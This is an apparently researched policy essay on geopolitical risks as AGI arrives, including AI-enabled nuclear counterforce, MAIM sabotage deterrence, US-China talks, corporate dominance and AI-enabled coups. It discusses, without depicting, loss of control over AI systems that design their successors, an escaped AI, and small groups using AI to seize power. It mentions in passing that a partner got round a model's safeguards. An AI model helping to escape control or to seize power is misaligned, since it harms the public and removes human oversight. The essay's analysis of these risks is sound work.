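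In *Correspondence* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press give no valid technical basis for thinking American submarines are vulnerable. Their objection matters most if China leads in AI. If the United States leads, what matters is how well Russian and Chinese submarines can hide. The Cold War record suggests that one side's submarines can be much easier to find than the other's.

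Lieber and Press expect the strongest nuclear powers to keep forces that can survive an attack, while weaker ones with small arsenals struggle to do so. They first warned in 2006 that mutual assured destruction was ending, and American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that they repeated the warning 17 years later. No state has attempted a disarming nuclear attack in that time. That is weak evidence about whether one would work, but it suggests that governments need much more than a favourable trend before they will try.

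### Pimpale on a large AI lead

Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that attackers have been unable to find every weapon and intercept every surviving missile mostly because the necessary equipment costs too much. He thinks that if AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, the leading country might be able to afford that equipment by the mid-2030s.

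He explains this with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins the spending race. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the side building interceptors wins.

This example needs a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale predicts only a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware. That would make interceptors and missiles cost the same. A leader with a much larger economy than its rival could still win at that price, but a leader with an economy of about the same size could not count on winning.

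Pimpale's evidence also makes a tenfold fall in costs look difficult. At two American rocket companies, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration for another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that for nothing, production would still cost 31 to 51 per cent of what the companies spend now. To get down to a tenth, they would also have to cut production costs by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale replies that many components are expensive mainly because of research and testing. For example, a device that satellites use for orientation can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. This makes large savings plausible, though someone would still have to do the physical work, and he doesn't assume any progress in robotics.

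More accurate weapons could also weaken the moral barrier. Pimpale estimates that future ones might disarm a country while killing tens of thousands of people instead of millions, a death toll he considers within the range of wars that states are willing to start. If the attack failed, though, retaliation could still kill millions, mostly on the attacker's side.

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer essay by Pimpale, estimates that the leader would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could try. The leader could prepare in secret, which would give its rival less chance to respond but would work only if the leader fought a nuclear war. Or it could let the rival see what it was building, hoping the rival would give in without a fight. The second approach is closer to what the first controllers of AGI would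 presumably want, but it would give the rival years to prepare.

### What gradual arrival changes

Winter-Levy compares how fast the leader turns AI progress into a military advantage with how fast its rivals adapt. If the leader is faster, it might be able to disarm its rivals before they adapt. He and Lalwani accept that a takeoff lasting weeks or months could change their conclusions. But even then, a government would need time to test new systems, decide whether to trust them and change its military plans.

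A gradual takeoff gives defenders more time, and some of them would also have AI nearly as good as the leader's. Suppose the leader needs two years to build what Pimpale describes, and its rival is seven months behind, as China is behind the United States today. If the lag stayed the same, for the last 17 months the rival would have AI at least as good as the leader had when it started. It could use that AI to make its own missiles and decoys cheaper. Pimpale's argument that the cost-exchange ratio would reverse assumes that the defender's costs stay the same, which is reasonable for a country far behind but much less so for a close competitor. He does say that a smaller lead would make the whole project harder.

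Russia would be in a worse position. Pimpale expects it to have no significant AI industry of its own and to depend on open models several years old. But it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, and many useful countermeasures, such as decoys and more frequent movement, need little advanced technology. These might protect Russia for a few years, but over ten or fifteen, a leader whose economy had grown to a hundred times Russia's could perhaps afford to counter everything Russia built. Economic dominance could therefore lead to military dominance even without a sudden AI breakthrough in finding submarines.

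Some countermeasures also take many years. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, warn in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* that defence planning assumes science will advance at a familiar pace. The first of America's new missile submarines will take about 11 years to build, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten. If AI found a serious weakness in either, the United States might not be able to fix it in time. They think the country could probably keep some means of retaliation by preparing many different kinds, but that doing so would risk starting an arms race.

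How much warning a defender gets depends on what the leader improves. Rivals would see thousands of new satellites or interceptors and could respond while the leader was still building them. They might not notice a program that finds their launchers in images the leader already collects. Winter-Levy thinks such hidden improvements could open larger windows. The leader would still have to act before the defender changed its habits for some other reason, and it could not confirm in advance that the window was real.

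A nuclear power may take dangerous steps to protect its arsenal even if it only suspects that a rival has a window in which to destroy it. The fastest steps are changes in procedure, such as putting more missiles on alert or letting officers launch them without an order from the capital. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how the fear of losing its weapons could push a nuclear power towards hair-trigger alert, where it has to take ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect that some states might also build systems that retaliate automatically. Each of these steps makes a successful disarming attack less likely but raises the risk of accidental war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that the states least confident in their forces, perhaps North Korea or Pakistan, will be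 the most tempted to hand nuclear tasks to AI.

The two sides could instead agree to limit interceptors, satellites or the computing power they use for weapons research. Pimpale doubts that a clear leader would sign a treaty that helped only its rival. If so, the best time to negotiate is before anyone knows who will be far ahead, and a gradual takeoff would make that period longer. Governments have not used this time well so far. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States has not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since then. A worried follower might also try to sabotage the leader's AI projects before the lead became decisive.

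### What nuclear weapons would not prevent

Nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes are very high for the country making them. In Goldstein and Salib's example, American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Russia knew the United States would not risk its own cities over it. They expect a country with AGI to win wars of this kind much more easily and perhaps to start more of them. If China won the race, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it might be unable to resist Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

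Even nuclear powers can attack each other directly if the attacks are limited. Kimball says India struck infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their war in 2025. A leader with AGI could similarly use small cyberattacks, sanctions or political interference, each too minor to justify a nuclear response. Winter-Levy notes that states have a very mixed record of coercing nuclear powers by such means. AGI might make those methods work better, but the leader would have to guess how far it could go without provoking a nuclear response, and a wrong guess could be catastrophic.

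Economic dominance is harder still to deter, because a country can outgrow the others, as in Davidson's scenario, without attacking anyone. A follower could threaten nuclear war unless the leader shared its technology, but the leader would have little reason to believe the threat, because carrying it out would destroy the follower too. The same problem would arise if the leader began to claim most of the solar system's energy, because no single space launch would be worth a war. By the time the launches added up to something that mattered, the follower might have lost its chance to compete.

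Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 184 have no nuclear weapons, including Japan, Germany, South Korea and the Netherlands, where the chip-machine maker ASML is based. A leader that could not coerce Russia could still put heavy pressure on these states, and through them on everyone who depends on their factories.

Many of the countries that could fall behind rely on the United States to retaliate on their behalf. That promise would be less credible if China had AGI first and could win a conventional war near its own borders, since the United States would have to threaten nuclear war to save an ally. If the United States had AGI first, its allies would depend for protection on a country whose power they had reason to fear. Some might decide to build their own nuclear weapons. Japan and South Korea could probably do so within a few years, but their arsenals would be small at first and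 therefore easier to destroy.

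## What could rivals do while the lead is still growing?

Gradual arrival of AGI gives rivals months or years of warning, whereas after a sudden arrival they might learn of the leader's advantage only when it was already overwhelming. They can use that time to catch up, form a coalition, withhold inputs the leader needs, sabotage its projects or negotiate limits. Their choice depends partly on whether they expect to close the gap. A country that expects to be helpless in five years has more reason to act early than one that expects to catch up.

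### Catching up

For a close follower, catching up is the least dangerous response. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate about sabotaging artificial superintelligence (ASI), notes that China may see no need for more drastic action if takeoff is slow, or if it can keep stealing the leader's models well into an intelligence explosion. The main obstacle is computing power, since China might have too little to compete even with the same models.

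The United States is trying to keep that obstacle in place. Its older export controls covered shipments of chips, which left Chinese companies free to rent computing power from data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close this gap. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is tiny by the standards of leading AI companies. The rule can also apply to chips already abroad if a data centre later starts renting them out in this way.

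The same rule repeals a control on exporting the weights of advanced models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. That control was part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. American policy therefore relies even more on controlling hardware, which is harder to copy than software.

Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, says that export controls have failed and that China's AI industry is approaching parity. A lag of six or seven months in released models could count as near parity, but it doesn't prove that the controls failed, because China might have been ahead without them. His drone figures are more worrying for an American leader. He expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, while the Pentagon planned to reach 300,000 military drones by 2027. The Chinese figure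 presumably includes many civilian drones, but a country that can manufacture so much might offset a modest lag in AI by building more machines to run its AI on.

The danger for a follower is overconfidence. While it believes it can catch up, it has little reason to accept the losses from an embargo or offer concessions in a treaty. If it is wrong, it may not find out until those options no longer work.

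### Joining forces

Weaker states sometimes form a balancing coalition, an alliance to keep the strongest state from dominating them. If every other country joined one against a leading United States, the coalition would produce about three-quarters of world output. But by the Council of Economic Advisers' estimate for 2025, it would have only about a third as much AI computing capacity as the United States. Its members could afford to build more, but that would take years.

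States also don't automatically unite against the most powerful one. After 1945, western Europe and Japan sided with the United States, the strongest country, because they feared the Soviet Union more. Many of the Aztecs' neighbours joined Cortés for a similar reason. Japan and Taiwan would be very reluctant to help China contain an American lead. A Chinese lead would probably meet a stronger coalition, since most other rich countries are already American allies.

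The leader can also negotiate with possible coalition members one at a time, offering AI services or military protection to any country that stays out. Each country would prefer the others to take on the burden of resisting. If AGI arrives gradually, rivals have more time to organise a coalition, but the leader has the same extra time to divide them.

Fear of losing control of AI might lead countries that don't fear the leader itself to join rivals in trying to restrain it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that even a state's allies would have good reason to be alarmed if it let AI systems design their successors with little human supervision, since a system that escaped control would threaten them too.

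### Withholding what the leader needs

A few countries supply essential inputs for AI hardware, and they could stop selling to the leader. The Netherlands has ASML, and China has rare earths and other minerals. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until the end of November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the new American chip rule. A wider trade truce was due to last until 10 January 2027.

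An embargo leaves the leader with all the chips it already has. If its computing power would otherwise double every six months, a year without new chips would leave it with a quarter of what it had planned. This shortfall would matter a lot in a takeoff lasting several years and much less in one lasting a few months. The leader would probably have stockpiles, substitutes and smuggled chips, so it would lose less.

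An embargo also costs the supplier its sales and invites retaliation. RAND's simulations suggest that such measures work best early, but that is when governments are least likely to accept these drawbacks, because the leader doesn't yet look very dangerous.

### The preventive-war problem

A state may start a war mainly because it expects to be weaker later. The Americans who wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s feared losing their advantage. A rival that is behind in AGI might attack because it fears falling further behind.

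Suppose a leading country and a follower each have half of something worth 100. The follower thinks a war today would leave it with half but cause it losses of 20, so war is worth 30 to it. If the leader gains a decisive advantage, the follower will be left with only 10. The leader could offer it a permanent share of 40, and both countries would be better off than if they fought. But once the leader was strong enough to take 90, nothing would force it to keep its word. The follower might therefore go to war now, even though both countries would prefer a deal that held.

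The follower won't know whether the lead will become decisive. If it puts the probability of that at p, waiting is worth 10p + 50(1 − p), or 50 − 40p. It should act only if acting is worth more than waiting.

| What the follower could do | Cost to the follower | Value to the follower | Worth doing if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage that preserves the present balance | 5 | 45 | 12.5% |
| Conventional war | 20 | 30 | 50% |
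| War with probable nuclear retaliation | 38 | 12 | 95% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Nuclear weapons make a full-scale attack irrational unless the follower is almost certain that it is about to lose everything. They do much less to discourage sabotage, which can be worthwhile even if the leader is unlikely to dominate. Real sabotage might fail or lead to war, so the true threshold for it would be higher than the table's.

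Delaney finds it hard to imagine how the United States could bind itself in advance, because other countries could no longer put pressure on it once it had a decisive advantage. He raises the possibility of building a rule into America's AI systems that forbids them to help overthrow foreign governments and requires them to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. China would need a way to check that the systems followed the rule, and the United States might not want to restrict itself so severely.

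Delaney also distinguishes an advantage that would let the United States win from one that would let it win with almost no harm to itself. With only the first, the United States might leave China alone because a few Chinese nuclear weapons could survive, or because a conflict would disrupt its own rapid growth. This gives China some reassurance, but a conflict would probably do the United States less harm as its lead grew.

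Governments' beliefs about AGI may matter more than its actual capabilities. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, presents conflicting views on much of this. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not make a reliable disarming strike possible against a well-prepared nuclear power. Karl Mueller points out that even if such a strike is impossible, a state might attack first if it believes its rival is close to being capable of one.

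Mueller describes three ways for a leader to avert such an attack. It can protect or conceal its AI projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals by letting them see what it is doing and sharing some of the technology. These can undermine each other, because hiding a project from attack also makes it harder for rivals to trust. Retaliation is also difficult after a cyberattack or act of sabotage that nobody admits to.

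### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, proposed a system of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect that if a state tried to become the only one with superintelligence, rival great powers would disable its project before it was finished. If every state knows this, the threat should deter them from trying.

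MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state acts first to stop a project it considers an imminent threat. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is limited because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM can deter even if nobody can identify the saboteur, because a government that expects to lose its project has less reason to start it.

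MAIM depends on AI projects being easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja note that leading projects use billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and too hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Delaney lists possible attacks in order of severity, starting with cyberattacks on training runs and covert damage to cables and power connections. Assassinating researchers and firing missiles at data centres are more severe. The most extreme is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which could destroy electronics across the continental United States.

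Delaney, who had earlier criticised the proposal with Peter Wildeford, divides the argument into three claims and estimates a probability for each. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he puts the chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through such attacks at 60 per cent. If that happened, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage works as intended. The same estimates imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which would leave two nuclear powers in a continuing confrontation.

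### Red lines, hidden projects and escalation

Critics say MAIM has no clear red line, meaning an act that everyone knows will provoke a response. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts it with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is unmistakable. *Refining MAIM*, from the AI safety organisation MIRI, argues that stable deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and that MAIM as currently proposed does not meet these conditions. Delaney adds that a leader could increase its computing power and the size of its training runs in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

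Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the proposal does draw a red line at a large number of AI systems developing the next generation of AI with no human involvement. They also think vague threats can work. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has used a cyberattack to shut down the American power grid. If other messages fail, they say, rivals can use a small act of sabotage to warn the leader that it has gone too far.

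AI research becomes automated gradually, so a rival watching the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, for example, would find no obvious month in which to act. The power grid is a poor comparison because a national blackout is sudden and everybody would notice it. Vague threats might still deter the most blatant behaviour, such as handing all AI research to machines in a huge new data centre.

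A second group of objections concerns projects that rivals can't find or destroy. The leader might move its work into protected underground sites or spread training across many smaller sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this would take a lot of time and effort and so slow the leader down. Delaney suggests that China could also plant hidden flaws in American AI systems, or claim that it had, so that the United States would not trust them with military tasks.

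If a leader managed to protect its projects against hacking and covert sabotage, its rivals could threaten only missile attacks. *Against racing to AGI* warns that this would be dangerously unstable. Supporters of MAIM therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Delaney lists policies for people who favour MAIM, including forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening, and building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. But weak security would also help thieves, and a leader that wanted to keep its lead would be unlikely to accept it.

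Even a project that rivals can reliably destroy may be worth attempting. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whose criticism Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that stopping voluntarily and suffering an attack both mean losing the project. Suppose sabotage succeeds with probability q, success in AI is worth V, and a successful attack causes extra damage C on top of the loss of the project. A state that continues can expect

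(1 − q)V − qC

If stopping is worth nothing and C is zero, continuing is better whenever there is any chance of success. At q = 90 per cent, deterrence requires extra damage worth at least a ninth of V, and at 50 per cent it requires damage worth as much as V. To threaten that much harm, the rival would have to threaten something more valuable than a data centre, such as the power grid, which would increase the risk of war. It would be safer to make stopping worth more by having the rival stop too.

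Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race anyway. They say graduated threats would still slow such a state, make it spend resources on protection, steer it away from the riskiest methods and reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of a more modest policy, which would delay a bid for dominance but not necessarily prevent it.

Rehman and his colleagues also worry that a state might attack too early, acting on poor intelligence about its rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that this danger comes from the race itself, and that agreed thresholds and inspections would reduce it. They are right that governments could resort to sabotage without hearing of MAIM. Inspections would make mistakes less likely, but encouraging governments to see sabotage as normal self-defence could make attacks more common. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think a country with a weak AI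 industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Negotiation could give both sides a reason to stop, but each would need to be able to check that the other was complying. Ferguson thinks reliable verification is nearly impossible, because states can hide or falsify software and training data. In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so similar that inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example through special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets.

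That proposal would make military AI easier to recognise but would not by itself limit a country's lead. Hendrycks and Khoja want ways to verify where chips are and to inspect data centres with the help of AI. Ferguson's objection is less convincing against such limits, because a data centre large enough to train a leading model is much harder to hide than a program.

The two governments have agreed on much less. At a White House summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, with a meeting due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The American side calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The two leaders also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control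 and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal with events such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country or accidentally shutting down a hospital. Each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Such a channel could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would do little to reassure a country that feared the other's lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship allowed, partly because China is close enough behind the United States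 to believe it can catch up.

On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The United States announced its new chip rule on 16 November, and Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this.

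So far the two countries have mostly discussed dangers to both. They have not publicly agreed to limit computing power, AI research or what the leading country may do with its advantage. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, and the chip rule is meant to preserve the American lead.

### When warning is not enough

Early warning helps a rival government only if it notices the danger, understands it and has time to respond. Delaney expects China to watch American projects closely, since their security probably isn't good enough to keep Chinese spies out. Those spies might discover leads that laboratories hide from the public. A smaller country without such an intelligence service could miss them. Even China might misjudge what a new system would make possible, and Delaney notes that influential people there seem less convinced than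 their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence.

American officials are uncertain too. For *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security leaders and found nobody confident of predicting how AI would affect the balance of power. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. A government this uncertain might do nothing until it was too late, or it might attack a project that would never have given anyone a decisive advantage.

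Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND and Perry World House collection that a long period of such ambiguity is the main danger, and that a faster, more open race might be safer because states would understand one another's abilities sooner. Miles Brundage, by contrast, argues that speed is itself dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, which countries racing for a decisive advantage have strong reasons to avoid.

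The critic David Abecassis thinks automated AI research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. That would be long enough for a cyberattack, but governments often need longer to make and enforce policy. The United States published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, never enforced it, and repealed it 22 months later. The leader's government may also be slow. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it, so rivals might still have some time after the leader builds a much better system.

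The options that take longest are mostly peaceful. In a takeoff lasting five or ten years, rivals could build chip factories, form alliances and work out how to verify a treaty. If they had only six months, they could do little except steal the leader's technology, sabotage its projects or accept whatever terms it offered.

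## Could a company or a small group inside a state exploit the lead?

Private companies build the best American AI models, so the first controllers of AGI may be a handful of executives. They could try to make their company richer than everyone else combined, or to take over a government that already has an army and collects taxes. Politicians or generals could attempt the same takeover with AI that a company built for them.

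### Davidson's trillion-dollar company

In his Forethought article on whether a country could outgrow the world, Davidson also describes a scenario that begins with a company getting a monopoly on the best AI. It might do this by automating AI research before anyone else, then using its better software to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. It might also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its competitors with cyberattacks. Once it had a monopoly, it would control nearly all the world's capacity for skilled mental work.

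That would not be enough to produce most of the world's output, which also requires factories, machines and vehicles. Davidson puts the world's stock of this physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that spent $1 trillion a year on it, more than the US government does, still could not buy a majority. It would need factories and robots that build more factories and robots. He imagines that it starts with $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months before a competitor gets similar AI. If the capital doubles every month, the company ends up with

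$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

and owns more than everyone else. The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Time needed to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 9 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, which would leave the company far short. The starting sum is also generous, since Anthropic would need 25 years to spend a trillion dollars at the rate it was spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

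Davidson later decided that he should have used the doubling time at the end of the burst of software progress, when the company would have much better AI and would have had longer to experiment. In the discussion of the Forethought article, a reader asked why he had used the doubling time just after AGI. Davidson explained that once the rest of the world also had AGI, it would have more factories than the company, build more robots, and learn more from building them. But this assumed that both sides would learn equally from each robot. A company with much smarter AI might learn far more, and it would keep that advantage until the burst ended and others caught up.

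In Davidson's revised scenario, the company has a six-month lead, $250 billion of physical capital, and a robot population that doubles about once a month at first, then faster. At a steady monthly doubling, $250 billion would become only $16 trillion in six months. To pass $400 trillion in that time, the company needs faster growth, with its capital doubling almost 11 times, or once every 17 days on average. If the growth rate doubled with every three doublings of capital, the company would reach $400 trillion in about four months. Nobody has evidence that could settle which of these growth patterns is closer to the truth. Davidson thinks the company's chances are better than he first thought, but he would still bet against it.

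Kokotajlo thinks a company might outgrow the rest of the world by trading with it. The company would sell software, drugs and films, and spend the money on raw materials and labour for its own robot economy. Once that economy was larger than everyone else's, the company would no longer need the money. Suppliers such as ASML would have the same bargaining power over a company as over a country, and Davidson adds that governments might tax the factories on their territory.

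One advantage a company has over a country is that a single management can refuse any sale that would help competitors copy its technology, whereas a country has many firms competing to make such sales. But in a gradual takeoff, a nine-month monopoly is hard for a company to get in the first place, because American laboratories now overtake one another every few months.

The scenario also requires the government not to intervene for months while a private company builds an industry that could produce weapons. Davidson imagines the company fighting antitrust cases in court, warning that any interference would wreck the economy, and making officials dependent on its services. He concedes the government would have very strong reasons to intervene.

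### The East India Company in Bengal

Britain let the East India Company become a territorial power and then spent a century taking control of it. The company received a royal charter in 1600 that gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For a century and a half it traded mostly from fortified ports. It fought the Mughal Empire in the late 1680s and lost. By the 1750s the empire had broken up into states that were independent in practice, and Bengal was one of the richest.

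In 1756 Bengal's ruler, Siraj ud-Daula, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook it for the Company with help from the Royal Navy, then joined a plot by Bengal's leading bankers and some of its generals. At Plassey in June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against an army of about 50,000. One of the plotters, Mir Jafar, commanded a large part of that army and kept his troops out of the fighting. The Company made him ruler, and he paid the Company and its officers enormous sums. The Company removed him three years later. It defeated his successor and the Mughal emperor at Buxar in 1764, and in 1765 it obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

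The East India Company gained control of Bengal's existing state by backing one faction against another, and used the taxes to pay an army that had about 200,000 soldiers by the early nineteenth century. This is much closer to a coup than to outgrowing a state with Davidson's self-copying factories.

Parliament at first wanted a share of the East India Company's money, and from 1767 it made the Company pay the Treasury £400,000 a year. It began to supervise the Company seriously only after 1772, when the Company could not pay its debts and asked for a loan. By then a famine in Bengal had killed perhaps several million people.

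| Year | What Parliament did | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent it £1.4 million, named a governor-general and council, and made it show ministers its letters about governing India | Its army, taxes and trade monopoly |
| 1784 | Put a government board in charge of its political, military and tax policy | Its trade and most appointments |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly on trade with India, except in tea | Its monopoly on trade with China |
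| 1833 | Ended its remaining trade | The administration of India on the Crown's behalf |
| 1858 | Transferred India to the Crown | Almost nothing |

Many members of Parliament owned shares in the Company, and in 1783 the Company campaigned against a bill that would have let commissioners chosen by Parliament run it. The king pressed the House of Lords to reject the bill and then dismissed the ministers who had proposed it. The law passed the following year was easier on the Company.

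After Plassey, Parliament took 16 years to pass its first serious law regulating the Company and 101 years to end the Company's rule. In a world changing ten times as fast, 16 years would correspond to about 19 months, and in one changing a hundred times as fast, to about two months. A modern government has a big advantage, though, because an AI company's executives and most of its data centres are within reach of the local police, whereas letters between London and Calcutta took about six months each way.

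After Parliament's victory over the East India Company, Bengal remained under British rule for another 89 years, now under the Crown. Similarly, if a government took over a dominant AI company, people in other countries might come under that government's control instead of the company's, with no more independence than before.

### Anthropic and the US government in 2026

The American government has already shown how quickly it can restrict an AI company. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to stop foreigners from using either model without an export licence. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The government said a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards.

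Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the order disproportionate but switched the models off worldwide. Anthropic could switch them back on only after nearly three weeks of negotiation. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) also describes a ban of several weeks over cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI limited the first release of its new models, including GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners in response to a request rather than an order, though it objected to making this a permanent practice.

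Anthropic had been in a separate dispute with the Pentagon since March, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for firms linked to foreign adversaries. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that two lawsuits followed. An appeals court refused to suspend the label in one, and a federal judge suspended it in the other. The courts therefore give companies some protection, but Anthropic obeyed the June order without waiting for a court.

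Laboratories also depend on investors for funding, chipmakers for hardware, and power companies to run their data centres. News Anyway reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX also develops AI, so Anthropic relies on a competitor. Executives who planned to seize power would have to keep all these businesses cooperative, or at least unaware of the plan, until they no longer needed them.

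All these controls work best when outsiders can see what a company is doing. In *Tom Davidson*, an interview by Selcuk Gultasli for the European Center for Populism Studies, Davidson points out that people notice new data centres and some communities already oppose them. But a company could improve its algorithms enormously on the chips it already has, and few outsiders would know. In June the government was reacting to models Anthropic had announced and a flaw a partner had found. It might get no such warning about a model that never left the laboratory.

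A company could also use the government's power instead of resisting it. Kokotajlo finds it all too plausible that a laboratory with a lead of three to six months would persuade the government to combine the country's AI projects in order to beat China. The leading company's executives would then run the combined project with their competitors' chips, without anyone having to break the law.

Government control of laboratories is also dangerous, because a president who can decide who uses an AI system can reserve it for himself. For several days in late June, only selected American companies and government agencies could use Mythos 5. The government cited security, and there is no sign that anyone abused this access, but a faction planning a coup would value the same power to restrict access.

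### Why coups have needed many people

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Rulers have always needed soldiers to carry out their orders and officials to run the country. These people can refuse an illegal order, delay it, or tell a journalist. A would-be dictator therefore has to persuade or frighten many people, any of whom might reveal the plan.

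Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 100 people, and each has a 95 per cent chance of cooperating. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them cooperate is about 0.6 per cent. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the chance that the other ten all cooperate is about 60 per cent. Real decisions are not independent, because people often join a coup once it seems to be winning, so human refusal is a weaker protection than in this calculation. The possibility of refusal is still an important protection against coups, and AI could remove much of it.

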